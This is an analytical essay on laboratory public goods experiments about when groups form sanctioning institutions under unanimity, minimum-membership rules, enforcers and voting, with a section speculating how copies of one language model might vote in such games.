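Some groups behaved as this explanation suggests. In the 2006 paper, Kosfeld and colleagues followed four groups, two from each game, that had full institutions most of the time. None of them formed an institution in the first three rounds. Between rounds 4 and 8 they began to form full ones, which lasted at least four rounds. In each group, one player later stayed out at least once. The other three then voted down the three-member institution and sharply reduced their contributions. In three of the groups, the player who had stayed out offered to join again in the next round, and the full institution resumed.

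In the fourth group, a high-return one, a player stayed out for the first time in round 20, the last round. The vote on the three-member institution failed there too, even though the outsider had no later round in which to return. Whoever voted no can't have been trying to influence later behavior, so resentment or habit seems more likely. But this is a single vote, and the researchers picked the four groups as examples, so they don't show how common either motive was.

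Whatever their motive, players who rejected partial institutions took away most of the advantage of staying out. Suppose three players in the low-return game have offered to join an institution, and the fourth, who cares only about tokens, is deciding whether to join. Given the pass rates and the average contributions without an institution, joining would earn this player about 29.5 tokens on average and staying out about 29.4. If the others accepted every three-member institution, staying out would earn 44. In the high-return game, joining would earn about 50 and staying out about 45. This rough calculation, which Kosfeld and colleagues did not make, assumes that contributions after a failed vote don't depend on how many players had been willing to join, and it leaves out any effect on later rounds.

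The growing tendency to reject partial institutions fits this explanation, since players could have learned that refusing brings people back. But they could also have become more annoyed with anyone who kept staying out. If players refused partial institutions only to influence later rounds, more of these institutions should pass in the last round. In the high-return game, the number of partial institutions instead fell from five in round 19 to three in round 20, while the number of full ones fell from six to three. But with only eleven groups, a change of two is weak evidence.

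### Doing well enough without an institution

There is also a less dramatic reason to vote no. The theory values the absence of an institution at 20 tokens, but real players did better than that. In high-return rounds without an institution, they contributed 8.5 tokens on average. When all four players contribute a token, each of them gains 1.6 tokens overall, so the average player earned

20 + 1.6 × 8.5 = 33.6

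A two-member institution guarantees its members only 25. A participant who expected the average payoff from a round without an institution could therefore reject a two-member one without caring about fairness or discipline. The theory's threshold of two players assumes that players get only 20 without an institution, so it would be too low for people who cooperate to some extent anyway.

However, a three-member institution in the high-return game guarantees 38.3 tokens, more than the fallback of 33.6. The better fallback therefore can't explain why 63% of those institutions failed, although it reduces the cost of refusing from 18.3 tokens to 4.7. In the low-return game, average earnings without an institution were 22.5 tokens, 0.8 below what a three-member institution guarantees. A slight dislike of subsidizing a free rider would be enough to turn that vote against the institution.

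But members can usually expect more than the guarantee. If both non-members contribute the average 10.1 tokens, members of a two-player institution in the high-return game earn about 38, which is again more than 33.6. A participant who refused on these grounds would have to expect low contributions from non-members but fairly high contributions from the same people without an institution. That expectation could be reasonable, because the averages come only from institutions that passed, and players may have accepted those because they expected the outsiders to be generous. But playing without an institution may have earned less than the average after some refusals, since contributions fell in the four example groups when the three-member vote failed. The published averages don't show which of these outcomes a voter expected.

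### What the votes cannot separate

The experiment does rule out some simpler explanations. Players weren't just failing to coordinate, since most of those who offered to join expected everyone else to do so. They were also willing to bind themselves, since they nearly always accepted full institutions once they had some experience. In Detemple and Kosfeld's four-player groups, even the people who voted against every three-member institution accepted 96% of the full ones.

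Fairness is much harder to distinguish from discipline. Both motives lead a participant to accept a full institution and refuse a partial one, and someone can have both. I think a mixture is most likely, because inequity aversion alone seems too weak to explain the high-return votes with three willing players, and discipline alone can't explain a refusal in round 20.

Mixing the groups after every round would help, since a player who refused would then gain little from persuading the outsider to join next time. An experiment by McEvoy and colleagues, described in Dannenberg and Gallier's review, reshuffled its groups. But a fixed minimum number of members decided whether the institution took effect, so the players could not vote down a profitable one. In another useful test, a computer would choose one player to stay outside. The payoffs would be just as unequal, but nobody would have refused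 to join, so there would be nobody to discipline. If people still voted no, the inequality itself would be the likely reason.

### What refusal gains and what it costs

Because players refused partial institutions, some groups formed full ones and others formed none. The predicted three-member institution in the low-return game would achieve 71% efficiency if it formed in every round. The actual groups achieved 51% over the whole experiment and 62% in the last six rounds. They often formed full institutions, which are better than the predicted one, but 125 of their rounds, more than half, ended without any institution. In 50 of those 125 rounds, three players had been willing to join, but at least one of them voted no.

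In the high-return game, by contrast, the real groups reached 70% efficiency, while the predicted two-member institution would achieve only 48%. Holding out for more members looks like a good policy here, though the voting rules can't account for all of that efficiency, since the control groups reached 62% without any institutions. Refusal still left players worse off when it failed to bring in the others. In 62 of the 88 high-return rounds that ended without an institution, two or three players had been willing to join.

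Kosfeld and colleagues see these results as support for the "generality principle" of the economists James Buchanan and Roger Congleton, which holds that political rules should treat everyone equally. The experiment suggests that general rules are easier to agree on. But many of the low-return groups would have earned more by accepting a rule that left someone out, so the results don't show that a group should reject every such rule.

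Their real-world example is the Kyoto Protocol. The United States withdrew from the treaty in 2001 but would still benefit from other countries' emission cuts. Australia's environment minister at the time, Robert Hill, doubted that "the Kyoto Protocol will succeed without the United States". In 2006, a Dutch government advisory council recommended that the Netherlands not stick too closely to the Kyoto criteria, partly because large countries such as the United States had not ratified the treaty. Kosfeld and colleagues suggest that governments, like the players in Amsterdam, may be less willing to accept an obligation when others are free to ignore it.

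They offer Kyoto as an illustration, not a test, and it differs from the experiment in important ways. The treaty took effect in 2005 without the United States, so a partial institution did form. Countries also differ in size, while the four players were interchangeable. When a very large emitter stays out, the remaining members may doubt that their own cuts will achieve enough to be worth the cost, even if they don't mind the unfairness. Either concern could explain Hill's remark.

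## Larger groups: one objector is enough

A climate treaty needs the support of far more than four countries, and a dozen agents could easily share a database. To find out whether the Amsterdam results hold in larger groups, Detemple and Kosfeld ran the institution formation game with groups of four, eight and twelve people. Institutions formed in 39% of rounds in groups of four, 15% in groups of eight and 11% in groups of twelve. Most people in the larger groups would accept an institution that left out one or two players. But under the unanimity rule a single objector can block it, and most of the larger groups had at least one.

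### Changing only the size of the group

The experiment involved 308 students from Frankfurt, who played online in 2020 because of the pandemic. They formed 14 groups of four, 15 groups of eight and 11 groups of twelve, and each group stayed together for 20 rounds. Every player had 10 points per round. An institution contributed all its members' points automatically and charged each member 1 point, whereas the Amsterdam members had split a fixed cost.

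To stop the larger groups from having more to gain, Detemple and Kosfeld kept the multiplier at 2.4, so the return to each player fell from 0.6 in groups of four to 0.3 in groups of eight and 0.2 in groups of twelve. (The translated instructions print 0.15 for groups of twelve, but they also say that each point adds 2.4 to the group's earnings, so this is probably a misprint.) With s members in a group of n, and nothing from the non-members, each member earns

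24 × s/n − 1

and each non-member earns 11 points more than that. Earnings depend only on the share of the group that joins.

| Share of the group that joins | Each member earns | Each non-member earns |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 10 |
| Half | 11 | 22 |
| Three-quarters | 17 | 28 |
| 7 of 8 | 20 | 31 |
| 11 of 12 | 21 | 32 |
| Everyone | 23 | – |

The threshold is half the group at every size, or two, four or six members. If players cared only about their own points, groups of all three sizes should therefore form institutions that include the same share of their members.

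### Three ways in which size could matter

Fairness complicates this prediction. Detemple and Kosfeld (2023), in *Fairness and Inequality in Institution Formation*, an earlier version of the study, distinguished three effects of group size on partial institutions:

- **The preference effect.** People may care less about fairness in larger groups, as some other experiments suggest. They would then object less to the same inequality.
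- **The threshold effect.** A larger group can come closer to full membership while still leaving somebody out. Eleven members out of twelve earn more than three out of four, and only one player in twelve is ahead of them, so it takes a stronger dislike of inequality to refuse.
- **The composition effect.** The more people vote, the more likely it is that at least one of them objects.

The first two effects would help partial institutions form, and the third would hinder them. The threshold effect is large in theory. In the Fehr–Schmidt formula, a participant needs an α above 1.9 to refuse an institution of three out of four, above 6.4 to refuse seven out of eight, and above 11 to refuse eleven out of twelve.

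### The composition effect wins

When all but one player were willing to join, the institution took effect 44% of the time in groups of four, 12% in groups of eight and 28% in groups of twelve. The drop from four to eight is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.034), and the evidence for a drop from four to twelve is slightly weaker (p = 0.057). The rise from eight to twelve could easily be chance. When exactly three-quarters of the group were willing, the rates were 44%, 10% and 6%.

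Group size had no visible effect on voters' preferences. Detemple and Kosfeld looked at how each person voted on nearly complete institutions, meaning those with at least three-quarters of the group but not all of it. Around a fifth of the people who voted on such institutions always voted against them, and this share did not differ significantly between group sizes. Neither did the share who always voted in favor, which was between 42% and 54%. But the share of groups with at least one person who always voted against rose from 42% for groups of four to 77% for groups of eight and 90% for groups of twelve.

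These objectors accepted full institutions 99% of the time in groups of eight and 100% of the time in groups of twelve. They resembled the other players in age, sex and field of study, and made about as many mistakes on the test of the rules. They expected 55% of the group to join, while everyone else expected 68%, so they weren't voting no out of surprise that someone had stayed out. However, a person who voted on only one nearly complete institution and rejected it also counts as a constant objector, so some constant objectors may not have had a settled policy.

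### The arithmetic of unanimity

If 18.6% of people are constant objectors, the probability that three randomly chosen voters include none is 0.814³, or about 54%. This probability falls quickly with more voters. The table compares this calculation with one based on the share of individual votes in favor when all but one player were willing. Both assume that voters are independent.

| | 3 of 4 willing | 7 of 8 willing | 11 of 12 willing |
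|---|---|---|---|
| Constant objectors | 18.6% | 24.5% | 15.9% |
| Chance that no voter is one | 54% | 14% | 15% |
| Individual votes in favor | 76% | 70% | 90% |
| Chance that every vote is in favor | 44% | 8% | 31% |
| **Votes that passed** | 44% | 12% | 28% |

The pass rate should be no higher than the chance that a group has no constant objector, because other people sometimes vote no too. In groups of four, the pass rate was ten percentage points below that limit, so occasional objectors could account for some of the failures. In groups of eight, it was only two points below, so constant objectors alone could account for nearly all the failures.

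In groups of twelve, the pass rate was almost twice the supposed limit, so at least one assumption behind the calculation must be wrong. The 15.9% comes from votes on institutions of nine, ten and eleven members, and people may have objected less when only one player was missing. Only eight of the eleven groups ever had exactly eleven willing players, and those eight may have been unusually cooperative. An objector can also be the one player who stays out and so has no vote. The second calculation avoids most of these problems and comes close to the actual rates at all three sizes. It shows that a vote requiring eleven people to agree fails more than two-thirds of the time, even when each person is 90% likely to support it.

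The votes in the groups of twelve are also hard to explain with inequity aversion, at least in its usual form. After a failed vote, players in these groups contributed 1.6 points on average and so earned about 12.2, while an institution of eleven guaranteed its members 21. A participant would need an α of almost 9 to refuse, and Fehr and Schmidt's distribution stops at 4. Yet one vote in ten was a refusal. Detemple and Kosfeld accept that the lack of a threshold effect may mean that dislike of earning less isn't the main motive, though they point out that objectors could dislike it strongly enough to refuse at any of these sizes.

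Alternatively, the formula may misdescribe how people compare themselves with others. It averages inequality over all the other players, so one free rider among eleven others counts for only an eleventh as much as in a two-player game. People may resent a free rider just as much in a large group. If they compare themselves only with the best-off player, the α needed to refuse (ignoring voluntary contributions) rises only from 0.64 in groups of four to 1 in groups of twelve, which would fit the steady share of objectors much better.

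### What the failures cost

Across all rounds, the share of proposed institutions that took effect fell from 41% in groups of four to 15% in groups of eight and 11% in groups of twelve. Average contributions fell from 6.0 points to 3.2 and then 2.4. Detemple and Kosfeld, who used contributions to measure efficiency, reported the drop from 6.0 to 3.2 in 2023 as a fall in efficiency of more than 47%.

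Average contributions were lower in larger groups partly because more votes failed, and partly because players gave less when a vote failed. When an institution formed, players contributed about 9 points on average, whatever the size of the group. When a vote failed, they contributed 3.7 points in groups of four, 2.2 in groups of eight and 1.6 in groups of twelve. Combining the formation rate of one group size with the contributions of another suggests that rarer institutions account for roughly half of the drop between four and eight players, and lower contributions without an institution account for the rest. Players in larger groups may have given less voluntarily because they lost more of each point they contributed, 0.8 in a group of twelve compared with 0.4 in a group of four. Repeated failures may also have discouraged them. The experiment can't separate these two causes because every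 group could form institutions.

### Why refusal stopped bringing people back

In groups of four, refusing a partial institution was a somewhat useful tactic. After a nearly complete institution failed, the player who had stayed out offered to join in the next round 45% of the time. In groups of eight and twelve, each outsider did so only 28% of the time. As a result, the whole group was willing to join in 37% of the votes in groups of four, 12% in groups of eight and 2% in groups of twelve.

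Detemple and Kosfeld blame the outsiders, because most participants offered to join again after a failure (86% in groups of four, 89% in groups of eight and 92% in groups of twelve). But every participant must return, and if players decide independently, the chance that all eleven participants in a group of twelve do so is 0.92¹¹, or about 40%. The outsider has a 28% chance of joining, so the chance that all twelve players are willing in the next round is 11%. The same calculation gives 12% for groups of eight and 29% for groups of four. Even if outsiders in groups of twelve had joined as often as those in groups of four, the chance would have been only 18%.

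It is less clear why outsiders became more stubborn. Detemple and Kosfeld suggest that people feel less social pressure in larger groups and find it easier to excuse themselves, but the experiment tested neither idea. Coordination could be another reason, because larger groups often had several outsiders, and one person joining doesn't complete the institution if another still refuses. Detemple and Kosfeld reject this explanation because a pure coordination problem would leave each outsider as likely to change their mind as before. They also note that offering to join is safe, since anyone who offers can still vote no. But an outsider who expects the others to stay out has little reason to offer, so a coordination problem could lower individual rates as well. More experience didn't solve the problem, as outsiders in the larger groups were just as reluctant in the last ten rounds.

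### If a majority could decide

Majority voting would remove the composition effect almost entirely. With the same individual votes, a simple majority would pass about 85% of the three-member institutions in groups of four, 87% of the seven-member ones in groups of eight and nearly all of the eleven-member ones in groups of twelve. Under majority rule, adding voters makes a proposal more likely to pass if most voters support it, while under unanimity it always makes passage less likely.

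These figures assume that the same people would offer to join and vote the same way. But offering to join would no longer be safe, because a majority could bind someone who had voted no. Detemple and Kosfeld also point out that many groups have no authority that could enforce a majority's decision on those who opposed it. The European Union's emissions trading system can use majority votes because the institutions behind it already exist.

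### If the voters are copies of one model

The composition effect depends on people being different from each other. AI agents may instead be copies of one language model, which would change the chance that a group includes an objector. The following is an inference from experiments on other tasks, none of which had copies vote on a partial institution.

Suppose that 16% of models would refuse any institution that leaves someone out, about the same share as among people in the groups of twelve. If eleven voters ran on eleven randomly chosen models, there would be no objector about 15% of the time. If all eleven were copies of one randomly chosen model, there would be no objector 84% of the time, and all eleven would object the rest of the time. With copies, the choice between unanimity and majority voting would hardly matter, because both rules give the same result when everyone votes the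 same way.

There is good evidence that copies of the same model behave alike. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) gave people and 16 language models open-ended prompts, such as to name a city. With no reward for matching, two copies of each model were more likely to give the same answer than two people were. When the experimenters rewarded different answers, copies still matched 27% of the time, compared with 3.5% for people. *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (2026) found that agents running on the same model sometimes made identical guesses in a group guessing task.

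If copies find it hard to act differently from one another, partial institutions may seldom come to a vote. An eleven-member institution can come to a vote only if one of the twelve copies stays out while the rest offer to join. If all twelve choose alike, the group gets either a proposal for a full institution or no proposal.

But copies of the same model behave less alike when their situations differ. In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues, 2026), copies of Llama 4 played a repeated prisoner's dilemma with their neighbors in a network. On a regular grid, where most players were in similar positions, individual cooperation rates varied much less among the copies than among people (a standard deviation of 0.069 versus 0.170). In an irregular network, where players had between 2 and 16 neighbors, the copies varied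 almost as much as people did (0.148 versus 0.158). An agent that has just contributed while another free-rode has a different history in its prompt from the free rider, so the two may vote differently even though they run on the same model.

Randomness can also prevent a unanimous vote. A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so a model that favors an institution may still sometimes vote against it. If each copy independently votes yes 95% of the time, all eleven do so only 57% of the time. Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) found in *Can AI Agents Agree?* that groups of identical agents often failed to settle on one number, even with nothing at stake and no saboteurs. Groups of four succeeded in 46.6% of runs and groups of 16 in 33.3%. However, these were small models that started from different numbers and had to converge through discussion, which is harder than voting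 yes or no on the same proposal. The larger of the two models succeeded far more often than the smaller one (67.4% against 15.8%), so more capable models may not have this difficulty.

A single agent running on a different model could bring partial institutions back. If it stays out, the eleven copies must decide whether to go ahead without it, and they will probably all accept or all refuse.

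## Changing the rules: minimum membership, punishing only the worst offender, and choice itself

In the Amsterdam and Frankfurt experiments, participants voted on whether enough players had offered to join. A group can instead set the required number in advance. It can also hire an enforcer with power over everyone, including players who refused to pay for it, or hold a vote that binds the losing side. Each change affects what a player gains by holding out.

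### Minimum membership

Under a minimum participation rule, an institution takes effect only if a set number of players join. Most environmental treaties have such a rule. The Kyoto Protocol, for example, needed ratification by at least 55 parties that accounted for at least 55% of 1990 emissions. Gerber, Neitzel and Wichardt compared three such rules in *Minimum Participation Rules for the Provision of Public Goods* (2012), with 196 students at the University of Hamburg in fixed groups of four. The groups played ten rounds with the same endowment and return as Amsterdam's low-return game (20 tokens and 0.4), but the institution was free and nobody voted on it. If enough players joined, the institution contributed all its members' tokens.

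Suppose three players are joining and the fourth is deciding what to do. If nobody contributes voluntarily, the fourth player earns:

| Rule | If it joins | If it stays out |
|---|---|---|
| All four must join | 32 | 20 |
| At least three must join | 32 | 44 |
| All four must join, but if that fails, three are enough on a second try | 32 | 44 if the other three join on the second try, otherwise 20 |

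The first rule removes the temptation to hold out, because the institution fails if any player stays out. Joining is also safe, since nobody has to contribute unless everybody does. Under the second rule, a player gains by staying out, and anyone who joins may end up supporting a free rider.

With the fallback, a failed first attempt needn't leave the group with nothing, but the fourth player also knows that the others can go ahead without it. If it thinks the chance of their doing so is above 50%, it expects to earn more by holding out than by joining, so the demand for full membership is no longer a credible threat.

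| | All four | At least three | All four, then three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds with a four-member institution | 57% | 9% | 35% |
| Rounds with a three-member institution | – | 35% | 18% |
| Rounds with any institution | 57% | 44% | 53% |
| Average contribution (out of 20) | 13.6 | 9.3 | 12.4 |

The weaker rules did not produce more institutions. The differences in the third row could be chance, but contributions were clearly lower when three members were enough from the start. If players decide independently, a 57% success rate for four-member institutions means that each player joined about 87% of the time. If players had been as willing to join under the second rule, at least three would have joined in 91% of rounds. At least three joined in only 44%, which implies that each player joined about 58% of the time and so was less willing to join when the requirement was lower.

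The fallback also weakened the demand for full membership. The first attempt succeeded in about a third of rounds, compared with 57% when there was no second chance. Yet holding out didn't pay particularly well, because a three-member institution followed only about a quarter of the failed first attempts. A lone hold-out may have done better, since that figure includes rounds in which several players refused. Under the two weaker rules, players who stayed out earned about 27 tokens on average, compared with 29 for players who joined under the strict rule.

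Second attempts succeeded less often than attempts under the plain three-member rule. This may be because, as Gerber and colleagues suggest, a failed first attempt reveals a free rider, which discourages fair-minded players from joining the second. But the groups that needed a second attempt had already failed once, so they were probably less cooperative to begin with.

They also take the many three-member institutions as evidence that most people don't mind inequality very much. They classify 19% to 25% of players under the two weaker rules as behaving like people who would refuse to support a free rider. This seems to conflict with the Amsterdam results, but the Hamburg players had no vote after learning that somebody had stayed out, so someone who joined hoping for a full institution could end up in a partial one.

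Many players seem to have regretted it. Under the plain three-member rule, the groups formed 49 three-member institutions in the first nine rounds. In 33 of these cases, the same group had no institution in the next round, and it had a full one in only one case. Members may have resented the free rider or wanted a turn at free riding themselves.

When players can choose the minimum membership, they usually choose the strictest one. Dannenberg and Gallier describe an experiment by McEvoy and colleagues in which groups of six voted on how many members an institution would need. They chose all six 77% of the time, and the institution then formed in 91% of cases. As in Frankfurt, unanimity is harder in larger groups. In another experiment with groups of ten, 93% of players were still willing to join in the last round when all ten had to. At that rate, if players decided independently, all ten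 would join only about half the time.

### Punishing only the lowest contributor

Players can't escape a rule by staying out if the rule applies to everyone. Andreoni and Gee (2012), in *Gun for hire*, tested an enforcer that has power over the whole group but fines only whoever contributes least. Each of four players has five tokens. A token is worth $3 to a player who keeps it, or $2 to each of the four if the player contributes it, so a player gains $1 by keeping a token.

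The enforcer fines the lowest contributor $3, plus $3 for each token it fell short of the second-lowest. This leaves it $3 worse off than the second-lowest. If players tie for lowest, they all pay, unless everyone has contributed all five tokens. If all four tie at fewer than five tokens, each pays $3.

The table shows four players, A, B, C and D, who start by contributing 1, 3, 4 and 5 tokens. At each step, one player that has just paid a fine changes its contribution to whatever would earn it the most if the others kept theirs the same.

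| Contributions (A, B, C, D) | Who pays a fine | Best response |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 3, 4, 5 | A pays $9 and earns $29 | A contributes 4 and would earn $35 |
| 4, 3, 4, 5 | B pays $6 and earns $32 | B contributes 5 and would earn $36 |
| 4, 5, 4, 5 | A and C pay $6 each and earn $33 each | A contributes 5 and would earn $38 |
| 5, 5, 4, 5 | C pays $6 and earns $35 | C contributes 5 and would earn $40 |
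| 5, 5, 5, 5 | Nobody, and all earn $40 | No change |

Whenever the lowest contributor contributes more, someone else becomes the lowest and has a reason to contribute more too. The process stops only when everyone contributes everything. A player who then dropped back to four tokens would gain $1 and pay a $6 fine.

In the experiment, 192 people played ten rounds with either no punishment or peer punishment only, and then ten rounds under rules that varied between sessions. The experimenters mixed the groups at random after every round. In some sessions they imposed the enforcer. In others, each group could hire it for the round by raising $2 from contributions of up to $1 per player. The table shows the sessions that began without any punishment.

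| | Average contribution (out of 5) | Average earnings |
|---|---|---|
| No punishment (first ten rounds) | 1.56 | $23.82 |
| Enforcer imposed | 4.57 | $37.28 |
| Enforcer available for hire | 4.16 | $35.44 |
| – rounds when the group hired it | 4.74 | $38.12 |
| – rounds when the group didn't | 0.71 | $19.55 |
| Peer punishment only | 4.11 | $30.69 |

Groups hired the enforcer 85% of the time. They raised more than the required $2 fee in 90% of cases, even though they didn't get the excess back. When players could also punish each other directly, groups still hired the enforcer 72% of the time. Peer punishment alone raised contributions almost as much as the option to hire did, but it used up far more money, an average of $5.86 per player per round compared with $1.35.

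This kind of partial enforcement should provoke less resentment than a partial institution, because a player who pays nothing towards the enforcer saves at most $1 and faces the same fines as everyone else. In the low-return game in Amsterdam, by contrast, a non-member who contributed nothing finished more than 20 tokens ahead of each member. A single objector also could not block the enforcer, because any two players could pay the whole fee.

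But punishing only the worst offender is also unfair. In the first row of the example, B and C also fall short but pay no penalty. B earns the most, $32, while D, who contributed everything, earns the least, $26. This unfairness shrinks as contributions rise and disappears once everyone contributes fully, whereas a non-member keeps its lead for as long as it stays out.

If players minded that the enforcer spared some offenders, they could punish those offenders themselves in the sessions with both kinds of punishment. They seldom did, and peer punishment cost only $0.63 per player per round when the group had hired the enforcer, compared with $4.74 in groups that had only peer punishment. Andreoni and Gee suggest, but did not test, that people may be content to let someone else punish offenders for them. There was also little to punish, since contributions averaged 4.55 tokens.

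The high hiring rate doesn't prove that fairness was the reason, because hiring the enforcer was also profitable. It cost an average of 50 cents per player and, in theory, raised each player's earnings from $15 to $40. A better test would compare this enforcer with one that could fine only the players who had signed up for it, like the monitor in the database example.

### Choosing a rule or having it imposed

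Groups that hired the enforcer contributed almost seven times as much as groups that didn't. Part of that gap could be due to selection, because people who vote or pay for sanctions may already be more cooperative and so would contribute more under any rules. Imposing the enforcer on other groups helps to solve this selection problem, because those groups didn't choose it. When the experimenters did this, contributions averaged 4.57 tokens, so most of the improvement must have come from the enforcer itself.

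Dannenberg and Gallier distinguish two further effects of choice. A vote gives players information about what the others intend to do, and having a say may itself make people cooperate more, which is sometimes called a democracy effect.

Tyran and Feld (2006), in *Achieving Compliance when Legal Sanctions are Non‐deterrent*, studied the effect of letting people choose a rule whose fine is too small to deter free riding. The details come from the 2002 working paper, *Why People Obey the Law*. At the University of St. Gallen, 102 students played a public goods game once, in groups of three. Each player had 20 points, and each point contributed returned 0.5 points to every group member. Anyone who contributed less than all 20 points paid a fixed fine, which was 4 points under the mild rule and 14 under the severe one. A player gains 10 points by keeping all 20 instead of contributing them, so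 only the severe fine deters someone who cares only about points.

The experimenters imposed the rules on 42 of the students. The other 60 voted on each rule, and the majority's decision applied to all three members of the group. Before learning the result, these students stated what they would contribute under each possible outcome of the vote.

| Share of points contributed | Mild fine | Severe fine |
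|---|---|---|
| Experimenters imposed the fine | 38% | 93% |
| Group voted for the fine | 64% | 96% |
| Group voted against the fine | 22% | 15% |
| All voting groups together | 47% | 76% |

Students contributed 30% without a fine or a vote, so the imposed mild fine raised contributions very little (Dannenberg and Gallier report an even lower figure under that fine, 33%). The same fine worked much better when the group had voted for it. The severe fine worked well whether it was imposed or voted for.

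Selection doesn't seem to explain the effect of the mild fine. Its supporters were no more cooperative than its opponents, and both contributed far more when their group accepted it. In groups that accepted the fine, people who had voted yes contributed 62% and people who had voted no contributed 68%. In groups that rejected it, the figures were 17% and 23%.

Expectations offer a better explanation. Students expected the other two players to contribute about 95% of their points if both had voted for the mild fine, and about 25% if neither had. Students who expected more also contributed more. So a yes vote may have worked as a kind of promise, even though the votes were anonymous.

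Other researchers separated the effects by carrying out the result of a vote only some of the time and otherwise letting chance decide. They could then compare people who had voted the same way and played under the same rule, but who got that rule either through the vote or by chance. In one such experiment, by Dal Bó and colleagues, 72% of players cooperated under a fine their group had chosen and 18% cooperated when their group had turned the fine down. The rule itself accounted for 66% of this gap, selection for 8% and having a say for 26%. In three other experiments that Dannenberg and Gallier review, having a say accounted for 13% to 40% of the gap. In one of these, with students and workers in China, having a say widened the gap mainly by lowering contributions after a group had failed to adopt the rule.

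Failure of this kind is the main argument against leaving the choice to the group. Across 26 experimental treatments, Dannenberg and Gallier compared groups that had chosen a rule with groups that had the same rule imposed on them. Cooperation was clearly higher under the chosen rule in 12, about the same or slightly higher in 13, and lower in one. But these comparisons leave out the groups that rejected the rule. In the 17 comparisons that included them, letting groups choose clearly raised cooperation in only two and lowered it in nine.

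In the St. Gallen figures, whether a vote does better than imposing the fine depends heavily on how severe the fine is. If contributions after each outcome stayed the same, a vote on the mild fine would do better than imposing it as long as more than 38% of groups accepted. For the severe fine, more than 96% would have to accept, because contributions were already high when it was imposed and much lower when groups rejected it. In the experiment, 75% of the voters were in groups that accepted the severe fine.

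According to Dannenberg and Gallier, between a third and two-thirds of groups or individuals typically adopt a rule at the first opportunity. With repeated votes, the share often rises above 80%, but a fixed cost can prevent this. In an experiment by Barrett and Dannenberg, about half the groups adopted a rule that cost nothing in the first vote, and all groups had it from the second vote on. When the rule had a fixed cost, no group adopted it at first and only half ever did. In *State or Nature?*, Kamei, Putterman and Tyran (2014) also found that formal sanctions were popular and efficient if they had no up-front cost.

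Experience helps much less when a rule binds only volunteers but benefits everyone. Across the survey's experiments with such rules, 51% of players opted in at the first opportunity and 49% at the last. None of the comparisons between chosen and imposed rules involved this kind of institution, so the benefits of choice may not carry over to it. In St. Gallen, people who voted against the mild fine still had to pay it if they withheld points, whereas an opt-in institution would not have bound them.

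Some recent experiments let language-model agents choose rules as well. In one task in *M3-BENCH* (2026), which tests how agents behave when their interests partly conflict, five agents vote by majority on a minimum contribution and on how much damage each punishment does. They then decide how much to contribute and whether to punish. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026) adds managers and elections to a public goods game. To isolate the effect of choosing, such experiments would also have to impose the same rules on other groups of the same agents. Teo imposed peer punishment on the Qwen models, and it did not raise contributions at any model size. Voting for a rule might still raise contributions, as it did with the mild fine in St. Gallen, if the agents treated each other's votes as evidence of what they would contribute.

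## Simulated populations that fund their own punishment

Some people think it unfair for an institution to leave somebody out and refuse it for that reason, but simulated players need not share this objection. In the models below, most players copy whoever earns more, and sanctioning institutions can still arise and last. How long these institutions last depends on whether they also fine those who don't pay for them and whether players can leave the game.

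### A population of imitators

In *Social learning promotes institutions for governing the commons*, a computer repeatedly draws five players at random from a population of, say, 100 and offers them a public goods game. Anyone who takes part can contribute 1 unit, which the computer triples and divides among the other participants. Each player earns 2 if everyone contributes and 0 if nobody does. A player can also stay out and earn 1, whatever the others do. The population can contain five types of player:

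- **Contributors** contribute but never punish.
- **Free riders** take part but contribute nothing.
- **Abstainers** stay out of the game.
- **Peer punishers** contribute, then spend 0.7 on each free rider in their group to fine it 0.7.
- **Fund payers** contribute, and before the game they also pay 0.7 into a punishment fund. The fund fines each free rider 0.7 for every fund payer in the group.

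From time to time, a player i compares its average earnings, Pᵢ, with those of a randomly chosen player j, and copies j's strategy with probability

1 / (1 + exp[−s(Pⱼ − Pᵢ)])

The number s measures how strongly earnings influence imitation. When s is very large, players always copy someone who earns more and never someone who earns less. Occasionally a player ignores earnings and switches to a random strategy.

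Without punishment, the population cycles. Free riders earn more than contributors and replace them. Once nobody contributes, abstainers earn more than free riders and replace them. Then a few players try contributing again, earn 2 when they meet each other, and spread among the abstainers.

Sigmund and colleagues worked out how much time the population spends in each state when s is very large and random switches are very rare. For 100 players, their formulas give these shares:

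| Punishment available | Contributors | Free riders | Abstainers | Peer punishers | Fund payers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 25% | 50% | – | – |
| Peer punishment | 2% | 2% | 2% | 94% | – |
| Fund that fines only free riders | 29% | 29% | 29% | – | 14% |
| Fund that also fines non-payers | 0% | 0% | 0% | – | 100% |
| Peer punishment and a fund that fines only free riders | 2% | 2% | 1% | 95% | under 1% |
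| Peer punishment and a fund that also fines non-payers | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

### How non-punishers undermine peer punishment

Suppose everyone is a peer punisher. Nobody free-rides, so nobody spends anything on punishment, and everyone earns 2. A player that stops being willing to punish but keeps contributing also earns 2. Imitation then favors neither type, and the number of non-punishers rises and falls by chance.

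Contributors who don't punish usually die out, but about once in every 100 attempts they replace the punishers entirely. A free rider saves 1 unit and would be fined 2.8 units if all four of the others punished it, so free riding becomes profitable once fewer than about 36% of the population would punish. Free riders then take over, abstainers replace them, and cooperation has to start again.

Fining non-punishers as well as free riders makes no difference in the model, because nobody can identify the non-punishers until free riders appear, and by then the punishers have disappeared.

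Still, the second-order problem does limited damage here, since peer punishers dominate 94% of the time. But if players experiment more, so that about 1% of updates are random switches, peer punishment breaks down so often that abstainers prevail.

### Why a fund that fines non-payers lasts

A contributor who skips the 0.7 payment earns more right away than those who pay it, unless the fund also fines non-payers. The table shows what one player would earn if everyone else paid into the fund.

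| Strategy | Fund fines only free riders | Fund also fines non-payers |
|---|---|---|
| Pay into the fund and contribute | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Contribute without paying into the fund | 2.0 | −0.8 |
| Free-ride | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Stay out | 1.0 | 1.0 |

In the middle column, contributors who don't pay into the fund spread until it is empty, and then free riders spread. In the right-hand column, every alternative earns less than paying, so the fund survives. No further rule is needed against people who fail to punish non-payers, because all punishment comes from the fund.

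This stability lowers earnings, since fund payers earn 1.3 each, while peer punishers with nobody to punish earn 2. If the fee were above 1, fund payers would earn less than abstainers and the fund would never become established.

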